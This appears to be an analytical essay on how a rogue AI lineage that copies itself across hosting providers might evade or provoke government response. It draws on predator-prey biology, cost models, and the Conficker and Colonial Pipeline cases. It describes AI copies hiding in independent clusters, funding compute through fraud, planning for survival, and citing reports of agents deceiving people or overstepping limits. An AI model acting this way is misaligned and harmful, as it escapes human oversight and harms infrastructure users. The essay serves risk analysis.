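# How a serious rogue-AI incident could reverse the stakes asymmetry

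## The stakes asymmetry and what reversing it would mean

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users. Much of the concern is about systems that could also copy themselves to other computers and keep the copies running on rented or stolen computing power. Such a system and the copies and modified versions that descend from it form a lineage.

Suppose a lineage of rogue AI copies runs on servers at forty hosting companies and pays its bills with small frauds. Any copies that a company finds and deletes are gone, but a company that misses them loses only some processing time and perhaps a few unpaid invoices. This difference in losses is the stakes asymmetry, and it suggests that the AI will put more effort into hiding than the company puts into looking. Now suppose one of these copies disables a region's hospitals, or investigators find it trying to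 order the ingredients of a pathogen. Such an incident could make the threat existential for the people hunting the AI too, and governments might then use the measures they keep for wars and epidemics.

The intuition that the side with more to lose tries harder comes from evolutionary biology. Biologists have debated it for more than forty years, and it has turned out to be less reliable than it sounds.

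### The rabbit and the fox

Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), named the idea the life-dinner principle, using an example from Aesop: the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit stands to lose his life and the fox only a meal. A rabbit that loses the race leaves no more offspring, while a fox that loses can hunt again. So a mutation that makes rabbits slightly slower disappears quickly, but one that does the same to foxes can linger, because slow foxes still breed. Dawkins and Krebs granted that a fox that fails often enough will starve, but it may have had cubs by then. Over many generations, the stronger selection on rabbits puts them ahead in the arms race.

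The step from unequal penalty to unequal selection went without a formal check for decades. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, supplied one in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*. Their first model has three parts:

- There are $N_x$ prey and $N_y$ predators. Each predator attacks at rate $a$, and a proportion $p$ of attacks end in a kill. Each prey animal therefore dies at rate $\mu_x + apN_y/N_x$, where $\mu_x$ covers disease, accidents and everything else that has nothing to do with this predator.
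- A predator dies at rate $\mu_y + b/(ap)$. The term $\mu_y$ is its baseline mortality, and $b$ measures how much missed meals hurt it. A small $b$ is the life-dinner assumption: the predator can afford to fail.
- Fitness is expected lifespan, which is one divided by the death rate. The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan that an animal gets from a slightly better $p$ (lower for prey, higher for predators).

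Selection then acts more strongly on prey than on predators only if

$$b < (ap)^2 \, \frac{N_y}{N_x} \, \frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}$$

So the principle requires more than a fox that can survive a failed hunt. With one attack per unit of time, half of attacks successful, and the same baseline mortality on both sides, it holds for any $b$ below 0.25 if foxes and rabbits are equally numerous, but only for $b$ below 0.025 if there are ten rabbits to each fox. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often heavily, so a given rabbit seldom meets a fox and seldom dies for being slow. Dawkins himself had described this counter-effect in 1982 as the rare-enemy principle. The mortality ratio has a similar effect, because running speed does little for rabbits' lifespan if they mostly die of disease. If the hunt were the only cause of death for both animals, selection on them would be equal, at $1/p$, however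 well the fox tolerated hunger.

In McLean and colleagues' second model, running speed evolves in both species and the faster animal wins each encounter. Predators end up faster when prey greatly outnumber them, sometimes by so much that nearly every attack succeeds. When the numbers are closer, prey end up faster, but never by so much that almost every attack fails. Selection also weakens on both sides once one is far ahead. If foxes are much faster than every rabbit, a slightly faster rabbit still gets eaten. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle is an "all else being equal" effect that other features of the contest easily override. They also cite food-web research in which traits for getting food typically evolved much faster than traits for avoiding being eaten, contrary to the popular version of the principle.

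### Prey that can kill the predator

Unlike a rabbit, which cannot hurt a fox, the rough-skinned newt can hurt almost anything that eats it because it carries tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison. The common garter snake hunts it anyway. Edmund Brodie III and Edmund Brodie Jr. used this pair in 1999 to argue that dangerous prey reduce the asymmetry in selection, because a snake that attacks too poisonous a newt loses its life, not just its dinner. In *Running with the Red Queen*, a 2014 review of coevolution research, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues accept the case as an important exception to the life-dinner principle and expect more equal selection wherever prey have dangerous physical or chemical defences.

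The evidence is mostly geographical. In the Brodies' data, reproduced in the online textbook Frozen Evolution, snakes from places without poisonous newts have little resistance to the toxin. Where newts and garter snakes live close together, the newts make stronger poison and the snakes have stronger resistance, according to Ask A Biologist, an educational site of Arizona State University. We would expect this pattern if each species were driving the other's evolution, but the evidence compares places and does not measure selection directly. Brockhurst and colleagues also point to populations where poison and resistance do not match, and suggest that the race may be winding down there. National Geographic's *Immune snakes outrun toxic newts in evolutionary arms races* describes resistant snakes that move more slowly. The biologist Hanifin speculates that if this handicap is bad enough, the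 snakes could begin to lose their resistance, so an animal may not keep a burdensome defence forever even when its life is at stake.

A larger limit is that the garter snake is unusual. The poison keeps most predators away from newts, so they never enter the arms race. Humphreys and Ruxton (2020), in *The dicey dinner dilemma*, turned this sort of caution into a general alternative to the life-dinner principle. They argue that a predator may call off an attack to avoid injury or death, and that this alone can cause low hunting success. A predator whose prey might kill it can either get better at hunting that prey or avoid it.

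Governments can leave things alone too. They can pay a ransom, abandon a damaged network, or decide to live with a hidden population of AI agents. But a newt is dangerous only to predators that attack it, while a rogue AI lineage that causes blackouts is dangerous if left alone, which should push defenders to try harder. If the lineage can also retaliate, or if the only way to remove it is to switch off systems that people depend on, then attacking it is dangerous as well, and the predators that learned to avoid newts become the better guide to what a government will do.

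### Parity, reversal and the hidden cluster

In its 2024 threat model of rogue replication, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, raised the concern that AI agents could run in hidden clusters of computers and that the authorities might fail to shut them down. Each cluster could have its own accounts, income and security arrangements, so a raid on one would reveal little about the others. States have found insurgent groups and hacker networks with that structure very hard to eliminate. But a rogue lineage needs advanced chips, and a world alert to the threat could control the supply of new ones more and more tightly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, took the more pessimistic view that reliable self-replication could be a "point of no return" for human oversight.

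*The AI Risk Spectrum* also explained why this had not happened yet. OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about two and a quarter hours half of the time, while autonomous replication seemed to require tasks of several weeks. That gap has since shrunk. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes agents that finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress is easy to verify. The same agents were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and modelling an adversary, which are the skills an AI would need to stay hidden from a government.

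METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

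This is reassuring about early 2026, but only in a narrow way. A company searching for agents on its own machines has a much easier job than a police force searching forty hosting companies in a dozen countries. The companies could also withdraw from the exercise without public notice, so METR had less independence than an auditor with legal powers. Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but it covered AI that speeds up AI research, not AI that escapes. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 earned no money and bought no computing power, as ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out, so they were not yet a lineage that could fund itself.

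A serious incident might lead to parity, where defenders also face ruin if they fail, or to reversal, where they have more to lose than the rogue AI does.

Reversal may sound impossible, since an AI that faces deletion would seem to have everything at stake. Copying is what makes it possible. A rabbit's death is the end of the rabbit, whereas the deletion of one cluster may cost a lineage very little. Suppose that there are fifty clusters, and that defenders have a 90 percent chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they get all fifty is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half of one percent. The lineage almost certainly survives, and any single raid costs it a fiftieth of its capacity. The defenders, meanwhile, may lose a power grid if they miss the one cluster that is preparing to attack it. In that encounter the stakes have already reversed,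 even if the lineage as a whole still has its existence to lose. (Independence carries much of the weight in this sum. If all the clusters share a weakness, one discovery could expose them together.)

### Where the analogy strains

Foxes get faster over many generations, and only because slow foxes leave fewer cubs. People can change what they are doing in an afternoon, before anyone has died, because they expect a loss. This favours the defenders, but a government responds only to losses it knows about and believes in, whereas selection acts on deaths whether or not any fox has noticed them. If a lineage does grave harm and investigators blame a criminal gang or a software fault, the government's response won't change even though the true stakes have. In practice, the response depends on the damage threshold, the level of visible harm at which a government stops treating a threat as routine.

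It is also unclear whether a rogue AI would be "running for its life" in any sense. Planning could lead to this if a system had a long-term goal and worked out that being deleted would keep it from achieving that goal. Selection could have the same effect. If copies vary, the ones still running after a year of raids will be those that were good at avoiding deletion, whatever goals they started with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns of systems that come to be optimized for survival and spread in this way. There is little evidence for the planning route so far. In its spring assessment, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

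A parasite may be a better comparison than a rabbit, since a lineage would live on other people's computers. *Application of the "life-dinner" principle largely predetermines the outcome* (Flegr, 2009) applies the principle to parasites and their hosts. A parasite that loses generally dies, while a host that loses generally suffers only some reduction in fitness. Killing the host is usually bad for the parasite too, so selection mostly makes parasites milder. Something similar could happen to a rogue AI. Nobody mobilizes against copies that steal a little computing power without making headlines, so those copies would outlast the ones that black out a city. The stakes asymmetry would then persist for as long as the lineage stayed mild. On this reasoning, a disaster is more likely to come from a young lineage that has not yet been hunted much, a reckless copy, or a system that has a larger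 goal than its own persistence and judges that it is time to stop hiding.

### Why a thousandfold stake does not buy a thousandfold effort

It is tempting to suppose that defenders who face ruin will try as hard as their ruin is large. A small model shows why they might not. Let $L$ be the loss that a defender expects if it does nothing. Each unit of effort $e$ costs $c$ and cuts the remaining expected loss by the same proportion, at a rate $k$, so that effort $e$ leaves an expected loss of $L\exp(-ke)$. The defender wants to keep the total bill as low as possible:

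$$L\exp(-ke) + ce$$

The bill is lowest where the last unit of effort saves exactly what it costs, that is, where $kL\exp(-ke) = c$. Solving for $e$ gives the best effort:

$$e^* = \frac{\ln(kL/c)}{k}$$

With $k$ and $c$ both equal to 1, a loss of 10 justifies an effort of 2.3 and a loss of 10,000 justifies 9.2, so raising the stakes a thousandfold only quadruples the effort. The early units of effort remove most of the danger, and every further 2.3 units divide what is left by ten, so each tenfold rise in the stakes adds only 2.3 units. When $L$ is no bigger than $c/k$, the best effort is zero, which is why the hosting company can reasonably do nothing about a few stolen processor hours.

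The result depends heavily on $k$, the effectiveness of the defender's effort, which may be low against a well-hidden lineage. If $k$ is 0.1, a nuisance with a loss of 10 justifies no effort, while a disaster with a loss of 10,000 justifies an effort of 69. Defenders with poor tools would also achieve less with their effort. At the best effort, the remaining expected loss is always $c/k$, which is 1 in the first example and 10 in the second, however high the stakes. Better detection lowers this loss by raising $k$, which greater alarm does not do.

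The exponential curve is an assumption, and real measures often come in discrete steps. A government, for example, either closes an airspace or leaves it open. The model also omits how long defenders take to start, how long they keep going, and how a rogue AI may react to being hunted. For someone who regards human extinction as an unlimited loss, the formula gives an unlimited answer, so the practical limit becomes the people and equipment a state can find.

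### A threat to everyone, a nuisance to each

The analysis so far has assumed a single defender who bears the whole loss. The real defenders are companies and countries that each bear part of it, and the protection one of them buys helps all the others, which creates a free-rider problem. Suppose that $n$ equal defenders each bear a loss of $L/n$ and pay for their own effort. Each stops when another unit of effort would cost it more than it would save, ignoring what that unit would save the others. The group's total effort is $\ln(kL/nc)/k$, or zero if each share of the loss is too small to justify any effort. With $k$ and $c$ again equal to 1, a hundred defenders compare with a single one as follows.

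| Total loss if nobody acts | Best effort, one defender | Expected loss left | Total effort, 100 separate defenders | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 | 2.3 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1 | 4.6 | 100 |

A hundred separate defenders who split a loss of 10,000 equally make the same total effort as one defender who faces a loss of 100. As a group they are at parity, but each acts as if it had a moderate problem. Equal shares are a pessimistic assumption, though. If one country or cloud company carries a fifth of the 10,000, it has reason to put in an effort of 7.6 by itself, even if the others contribute nothing. Total effort may therefore depend heavily on whether most of the loss from an incident falls on one large defender.

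*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, raises a related worry about authority. Once a self-sustaining population of agents has spread across many organisations' systems, no party has the standing to enforce a shutdown across all of them. The argument between countries about whether to slow AI development has the same structure, even before any disaster. The country that holds back bears the whole disadvantage, while its rivals share the added safety. US senators divided over this at a hearing on rogue AI in September 2026, where some feared that slowing down would hand China the lead, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

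An incident can ease the problem by changing what each party expects of the others. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, argued after resigning in September 2026 that warning shots like the July breach had made agreements between US labs to pace development "more viable" (NPR, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026). That is one insider's judgment about AI developers, who are few and know each other, and it may not apply to hosting companies and governments, which are far more numerous.

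### Three routes from stakes to action

If an incident raised the stakes to parity, this would affect the rogue AI only through what people did in response. The broadest response is state mobilization, in which a government shifts money, staff, authority and attention to one threat, well beyond routine defence. In the model, mobilization raises effort and gives the decision to a party that bears far more of the total loss than any single company. It may not raise $k$, because even a thousand extra investigators will find few hidden clusters if they don't know what one looks like.

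Infrastructure shutdown means deliberately switching off networks, computing or other services. It avoids part of that difficulty, because defenders don't need to find each copy if they can cut the power to every machine that might be running one. But hospitals, banks and the defenders themselves may use the same machines, so this response, more than any other, makes a government resemble a predator with poisonous prey. Shutdown also leaves stored copies in place, so the lineage can start again unless someone cleans the machines before they come back on.

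Emergency powers address the free-rider problem. Once a government has declared or found an emergency, and only then, these powers may let an official order a reluctant company to search its servers or disconnect them, regardless of the company's own share of the loss. Someone still has to find the AI's copies. Someone also has to determine that there is an emergency, which requires visible harm and investigators who are reasonably sure an AI caused it.

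## The Conficker worm, 2008 to 2010: coordination without a disaster

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. From November 2008 it spread to millions of Windows machines, which formed a botnet, a group of infected computers that someone can command remotely. Nobody knew at the time who controlled it or what it was for. Some experts thought it could cut whole countries off from the internet, but nothing like that happened. The case therefore gives some idea of how hard people will work against a self-copying program when they fear a disaster but none has happened yet.

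### The patch and the worm

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a Windows computer. The company normally released patches once a month, but attackers were already using this flaw, and a worm could exploit it without anyone clicking on anything. The first version of the worm, Conficker A, appeared on 21 November and targeted computers without the patch. The fullest account of what followed is the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "lessons learned" study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security that draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm. The study cites an estimate that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The attack attempts detected by sensors at SRI International, a research institute, rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to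 115,000.

Conficker B followed on 29 December. It also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, and it disabled popular antivirus programs. The worm got into the UK Ministry of Defence, Royal Navy warships and submarines, and more than 800 hospital computers in Sheffield, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the defenders' material. These infections were embarrassing and costly to clean up, but the worm did little except spread and protect itself. Researchers worried more about what its author might make it do next.

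### How the worm got its instructions

An author who runs a botnet from one fixed address loses it as soon as someone seizes the address. Conficker avoided this with a method that earlier malware had used on a smaller scale:

1. Every day, each infected machine put the date into a formula and got a list of 250 random-looking domain names. In Conficker A they were spread over five top-level domains (endings such as .com and .org), and in Conficker B over eight.
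2. The machine tried to contact the names on the list.
3. The author could run the same formula in advance, register just one of the names for a few dollars, and leave new code on a server there.
4. The machine ran the code only if it carried the author's cryptographic signature. So a rival who registered one of the names could not take over the botnet, and a defender could not use it to order the worm to delete itself.

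Researchers recovered the formula from the worm's code, so they could produce the lists too. They began to register the names before the author did and point them at "sinkholes", servers that record which machines connect but send no instructions back. This contained the botnet without removing the worm from the infected machines. The security company FireEye had tried the same thing in late 2008 against Srizbi, a spam botnet. It worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford to register the names and Srizbi's owners regained control.

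A lack of money also nearly ended the effort against Conficker. The A and B variants had separate lists of domain names, so defenders had to register 500 names a day. At first a small company called Support Intelligence did much of this at its own expense. It asked for financial help on 28 January 2009, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology by a security technologist at ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. Microsoft's account in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response* put the cost of commercial registration at thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future. This was a free-rider problem, because one small firm was paying much of the cost of protecting Windows users worldwide.

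Two things solved the problem for the time being. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, which it had never been asked to do before, and only three companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, so a handful of people could arrange to block most of the names in bulk. Several of them met in Atlanta on 3 February, at a conference on threats to the domain name system. The Chinese registry, which has close ties to the government, soon agreed to block the .cn names.

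On 12 February, twelve weeks after the worm appeared, Microsoft announced the partnership that became known as the Conficker Working Group and offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction. By then the group had registered every name on the lists for the next ten days. It had started as an email list for nine people and already had more than 30 member organisations.

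### From 250 names to 50,000

The worm's author was evidently following all this. A modified version of Conficker B, which researchers identified on 16 February, could receive new code without contacting a domain. Conficker C, a major rewrite, came later that month. (Microsoft called it D, and accounts of the worm often differ by a letter.) From 1 April, machines with this variant would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 110 top-level domains, most of which belonged to individual countries. They could also pass code directly to each other.

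The longer list helped the author, who needed only one name to go unblocked. Suppose the volunteers had a 99.99 percent chance of blocking each name. They would block all 250 names on about 98 percent of days, but all 50,000 on less than 1 percent. A single miss mattered less with the longer list, because each machine would try only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one open domain would reach about a hundredth of the machines that day. But those machines could pass the new code on to others. Some members of the group suspected that the huge list was a decoy to keep them busy, and that the real threat was the direct connections between machines.

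Conficker C also meant that the defenders needed consent from many more parties. Three companies had been enough to block most of the old names, but now the group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries, many of which had no formal relationship with ICANN. ICANN's staff sent out a briefing on what each registry should do, using whatever contact details they could find. Some registries wanted to check their domestic law first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Others refused to block names without a court order, which Piscitello describes as a serious obstacle when the list changes daily and even one day's delay can let the worm's author get past the block.

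Sources disagree about how many of the 110 registries cooperated. Microsoft says all of them were cooperating by 1 April. The Rendon Group says the vast majority did, and that a few thought the request would break their countries' rules. The Rendon Group's version is more believable because it comes from later interviews and fits Piscitello's chronology. Either way, the result was remarkable for a group that had no authority to compel anyone.

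Meanwhile, the volunteers had to keep blocking the names on the older lists, because machines with Conficker B could use them to fetch Conficker C. Some machines updated on 5 March. On 10 and 17 March the group mistakenly failed to register some names, and more machines updated. In all, the worm's author moved nearly a million machines to the new variant. On 19 March one member wrote to the others that they had lost the battle. This was too pessimistic, since several million machines still had the older variants and the author could not reach them.

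Some of the domain names the worm generated belonged to real websites, which could expect a flood of traffic from infected machines on the day their name came up. Southwest Airlines owned one of the names for 13 March and redirected it to a sinkhole. The group mistakenly took down a few legitimate sites and restored them after the owners complained. Nobody had given the volunteers legal authority to block domains, and the registries cooperated because they trusted the people asking.

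### What the blocking prevented

Newspaper and television reporters were waiting for a catastrophe on 1 April, but nothing happened. About a week later the worm's author used the direct connections between Conficker C machines to send out another variant, Conficker E. It installed one program that sent spam and another that displayed false virus warnings and sold a fake remedy. Conficker E was due to delete itself on 3 May. All this made it look as if the author had rented out the botnet for a month.

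Members of the group told the Rendon Group that their greatest success was keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet, and that their greatest failure was remediation, since millions of machines stayed infected. The success was partial, however, because the author never regained the use of the machines with Conficker A and B but did use those with Conficker C to commit fraud. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus program at $50 to $100 each.

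It is also hard to know how much worse things would have been without the blocking. Most of the people who judged it a success had taken part in it, and they reviewed a draft of the study. Some of them conceded that a determined author would have found a gap in the registrations, and according to the study, the worm's author did not seem to have tried very hard. In 2019 the journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote a book about the worm, offered a reason. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) recounts that Bowden relied on a little-read article in a restricted US government journal, which attributed Conficker to Ukrainian criminals. By this account, they had built a platform for theft that grew far beyond their plans, and so many experts were watching it that it became "too hot to use".

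If this is right, the attention may have protected people as much as blocking the domains did. The two effects are hard to separate, because the blocking was a large part of why people watched the botnet so closely.

### Specialists without governments

One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Members of US-CERT, the federal team for computer emergencies, joined the group's mailing list only in mid-March, almost four months after the worm appeared. Officials took information from the group and gave little back. Some researchers found that classified government briefings had copied their work word for word without credit. President Obama called the response to Conficker disorganized in a speech that May, and the group took this as a criticism of federal agencies rather than of itself.

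"Zero" is an exaggeration, though. The government funded SRI, whose analysis of the worm's code was essential to the blocking, and an FBI agent attended the meeting in Atlanta. Piscitello lists the FBI, the Secret Service and the Defense Department among the bodies that monitored the worm and cooperated against it before the group formed. But these contacts came mostly through personal acquaintances. No government treated Conficker as an emergency or assigned many of its own people to it.

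This may have been because Conficker had done so little damage, but the agencies may also simply have been badly organized, as Obama suggested. Some members also preferred that the US government play a supporting role, because they thought its leadership would politicize their dealings with other countries. The timing of the police response is better evidence that harm mattered. Asghari and colleagues report that law enforcement agencies stepped up their pursuit of the worm's creators after Conficker had delivered the fake antivirus program. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with the $72 million fraud. The police seem to have responded more to an ordinary crime with victims than to the possibility of a far greater attack.

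The specialists acted on the mere possibility of damage because they had taken the code apart and could see what the botnet was capable of, whereas an official would have had to take their word for it. Some also had commercial reasons to help, such as publicity, contacts and research data that they could sell. Microsoft was a large defender with customers to protect, so it had reason to act even if others didn't. The damage threshold for acting was therefore much lower for people who understood the threat and had something to lose from it than for governments.

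### Fatigue and the missing endgame

Many of the volunteers had full-time jobs and did this work on nights and weekends. In February and March, somebody had to check the lists every day, find out who owned any domain name already taken, and chase registries that had not replied. The most intense phase lasted about three months, and by May the mailing lists had gone fairly quiet.

When asked what advice they would give themselves if they could go back a year, members most often said to prepare for a longer effort. One said that a task involving the worm's encryption would have taken at least six months, and that nobody had started it because they didn't expect the collaboration to last that long. Several mentioned burnout. The study's recommendations include expecting a "long term battle" from the outset, rotating duties, and hiring two or three people to keep track of the daily work. With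 these measures, the volunteers might have had time to double-check their lists in March.

The effort also drew people away from other threats. Members disagreed about whether they could have handled two worms like Conficker at once. One thought they had already failed such a test, and that Zeus, a program criminals used for theft, had grown so large partly because everybody was working on Conficker. A threat that never does its worst can still do harm by occupying most of the people who know how to fight it.

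In February 2009 the group first discussed how the effort should end, but it never settled the question. Nearly all the national registries agreed to keep blocking names until the end of that year, some without much enthusiasm. A few later stopped blocking the names on Conficker C's list because of the cost or doubts about their legal position, but the registries that mattered for Conficker A and B stayed. When the study came out in January 2011, Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, reported that the group was still blocking tens of thousands of domains a day. The sinkholes were still recording calls from infected machines in September 2014, more than three years after the arrests.

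Some of the improvised arrangements became permanent. ICANN created a procedure for registries to request waivers of their contractual obligations during a security threat. A broader framework took until 2021, when registries announced a scheme that would let them register generated names pre-emptively without paying ICANN's fees (Murphy, 2021, *Registries unveil plan to tackle botnet abuse with mass takedowns*). In a March session transcribed by ICANN (2026), registries and registrars were still discussing possible improvements.

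### Millions of machines that nobody cleaned

Conficker persisted long after its author lost interest in it. The counts below use different measures, so they give only a rough idea of the decline. SecurityWeek's *Two Years After the Conficker Worm, Are We Still At Risk?*, by a member of the group, estimates the number of infected computers as half the number of internet addresses that contacted the sinkholes each day. DomainTools, an internet data company, counted only addresses. The figure in CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* covers infections over a whole year, so it could include the same computer more than once.

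| When | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | about 7 million systems | Piscitello |
| Early 2011 | about 2 million PCs, from 4 million addresses | SecurityWeek |
| 2014 | nearly 1 million machines | Asghari and colleagues |
| About 2015 | over 700,000 addresses | DomainTools |
| 2017 | over 2.5 million infections in the year | CyberScoop |
| 2019 | up to 500,000 machines | Bekker |

Asghari and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure the decline, using almost six years of sinkhole records from 62 countries. Internet providers often give a customer a new address, so the same computer can appear many times in a week's records. To limit this repeat counting, the researchers counted the addresses that appeared in an average hour. In most countries infections rose, levelled off and peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the group began blocking the domains.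 Much of the apparent drop between 2009 and 2011 in the table may therefore come from differences in counting.

After the peak, the number of infected machines followed a simple curve:

$$\text{bots}(t) = H e^{-\gamma (t - t_P)}$$

Here $H$ is the number at the peak, $t_P$ is the week of the peak, and $\gamma$ is the weekly rate of decline. The median country had a $\gamma$ of 0.009, so it lost about 37 percent of its infections each year. At that rate, the number halves in about a year and a half and falls to a thousandth in about fifteen years.

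By 2011 several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes to help internet providers warn infected customers and clean their machines. These programmes had no visible effect on Conficker. Infections peaked at much lower levels in countries with more developed technology and less pirated software, where users are more likely to install updates. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so its victims seem to have been people who replaced their computers less often than average. Two North American providers told researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others cleaned their machines but were soon reinfected.

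Asghari and colleagues also suggest that some providers may have ignored Conficker precisely because the group had neutralized it. Cleaning costs money, and a botnet that nobody can command does not look urgent. If so, the success of containment weakened the case for remediation. The providers' reasoning had a flaw, because a machine with Conficker is open to other infections too. About 15 percent of the addresses that called the sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. (The overlap was 6 percent when the researchers compared the two day by day, which reduces the errors from changing addresses.)

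The law was another obstacle. Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who came to lead the working group, complained in 2009 about a Canadian law against running programs on other people's computers without permission. It was meant to stop criminals, but it also stopped researchers and governments from releasing software that would disable a worm.

### A worm depends on its author

The blocking worked as well as it did because Conficker's machines could not adapt by themselves. A person or small group had to notice what the defenders were doing and take weeks to write each new variant. Once the defenders had cut off these people's access, millions of machines kept contacting addresses that never sent them orders. A copy of a rogue AI could plan for itself. Cutting its communications might keep it from coordinating with other copies, but it could still look for another channel, make money or attack whatever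 was within reach. Containing infected machines without cleaning them was a tolerable result against Conficker, but it would be a much worse one against a rogue AI.

The defenders also knew months in advance which domain names Conficker's machines would contact, because every copy contained the formula that generated them. Investigators who captured a copy of a rogue AI might likewise learn its current meeting places, but the other copies could agree on new ones as soon as they noticed the capture. This is a problem for the domain-name measures that RAND, a research organisation, has studied for use against a rogue AI.

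Scrutiny might also affect a rogue AI differently. Criminals who find their botnet too closely watched can abandon it and try another scheme, as Conficker's creators apparently did, giving up only potential income. A rogue AI that wanted to survive could not abandon all its copies, so the same scrutiny might only lead it to hide better.

A rogue AI would have more trouble than Conficker finding computers to run on. The worm could run on almost any unpatched PC, and it used so little of the computer's capacity that owners rarely noticed it. A capable AI model needs a great deal of memory and usually advanced chips, so defenders would have far fewer machines to search. Many of these would belong to cloud companies that keep records and employ security staff, rather than to people who ignore warnings about an old computer. Removing the AI could therefore be more practical than removing Conficker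 was, provided that the companies thought it worthwhile to search their servers for copies.

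## The Colonial Pipeline attack, 2021: a criminal nuisance becomes a security threat

In May 2021 ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, did the kind of damage that brings a president daily briefings, which Conficker never had. Ransomware gangs resemble a rogue AI lineage more than Conficker's machines did, because there are dozens of them, they copy each other's methods, and when police break one up its members can start another. After the attack on Colonial Pipeline, the US government mobilized against all of these gangs. It was responding to a fuel shortage rather than the threat of ruin, so the case tests only a mild form of reversal.

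### Before Colonial

Until about 2016, ransomware gangs mostly infected people's computers at random and asked for $75 to $750. The Atlantic Council's *Behind the rise of ransomware* (2022) describes how they then learned to break into organisations and lock whole networks. The average payment rose from less than $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to nearly $240,000 two years later. In many gangs, developers leased their software to "affiliates", who carried out the attacks and shared the proceeds.

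The federal government regarded ransomware as crime, less urgent than hacking by foreign spies, according to a June 2021 article in the Portland Press Herald. Officials saw each disruption as isolated and knew of no deaths. Cisco Talos, a security research group, complained that the government had largely left companies to handle the threat alone. The harm was already serious. During the pandemic, a single attack affected 250 US healthcare facilities, and a month later officials learned that a gang had access to more than 400 healthcare providers.

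Official attitudes to ransomware had begun to change before the pipeline closed. In autumn 2020 the military's Cyber Command temporarily disrupted Trickbot, a botnet of at least a million computers that criminals often used to launch ransomware. On 31 March 2021 Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, called ransomware a national security threat, as Culafi reported. Three weeks later, *U.S. takes new aim at ransomware after most costly year* (Tucker, 2021) described a new Justice Department task force of prosecutors and FBI agents.

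### The company that closed its own pipeline

Colonial's pipeline runs about 5,500 miles from refineries near Houston to the New York area and carries roughly 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast. On 7 May, an affiliate of a gang called DarkSide used ransomware to lock computers on the company's business network. The ransomware did not reach the systems that run the pipeline. An advisory by the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, says Colonial disconnected some of those systems itself to keep them safe. Krebs on Security (2021), a news site, notes that several publications instead cited a problem with the company's billing.

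Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, on 8 May, but the pipeline stayed shut for five or six days. Drivers across the Southeast began panic buying, according to Georgetown Law's *Cybersecurity Policy Responses to the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack*. Hundreds of filling stations ran dry and airlines had to rethink their refuelling, Verdict reported. A federal regulator later proposed fining Colonial $986,000 because it had not prepared properly for a manual shutdown and restart, which had made the national effects worse.

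The damage that alarmed Washington therefore came more from Colonial's precautionary shutdown of its pipeline than from DarkSide's software. A rogue AI incident could escalate in the same way. An operator that found unknown agents on its office network might be unable to rule out that they had reached its control systems, and might switch those off too.

### Two days for trucks, three weeks for rules

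The government took its first emergency measure within two days. On 9 May, the Transportation Department declared a regional emergency so that lorry drivers carrying fuel in 17 states and Washington, DC could work longer hours, according to CyberScoop's *US issues emergency declaration following Colonial Pipeline ransomware incident, relaxing transport rules*. By 11 May, a White House fact sheet (2021) listed a response group drawn from nine departments and agencies, a one-week waiver of fuel standards, and surveys of the ships and trains that might carry fuel instead. Florida, New York and Virginia issued their own emergency orders. The fact sheet listed little action against the hackers beyond an FBI alert about DarkSide's software and some security advice.

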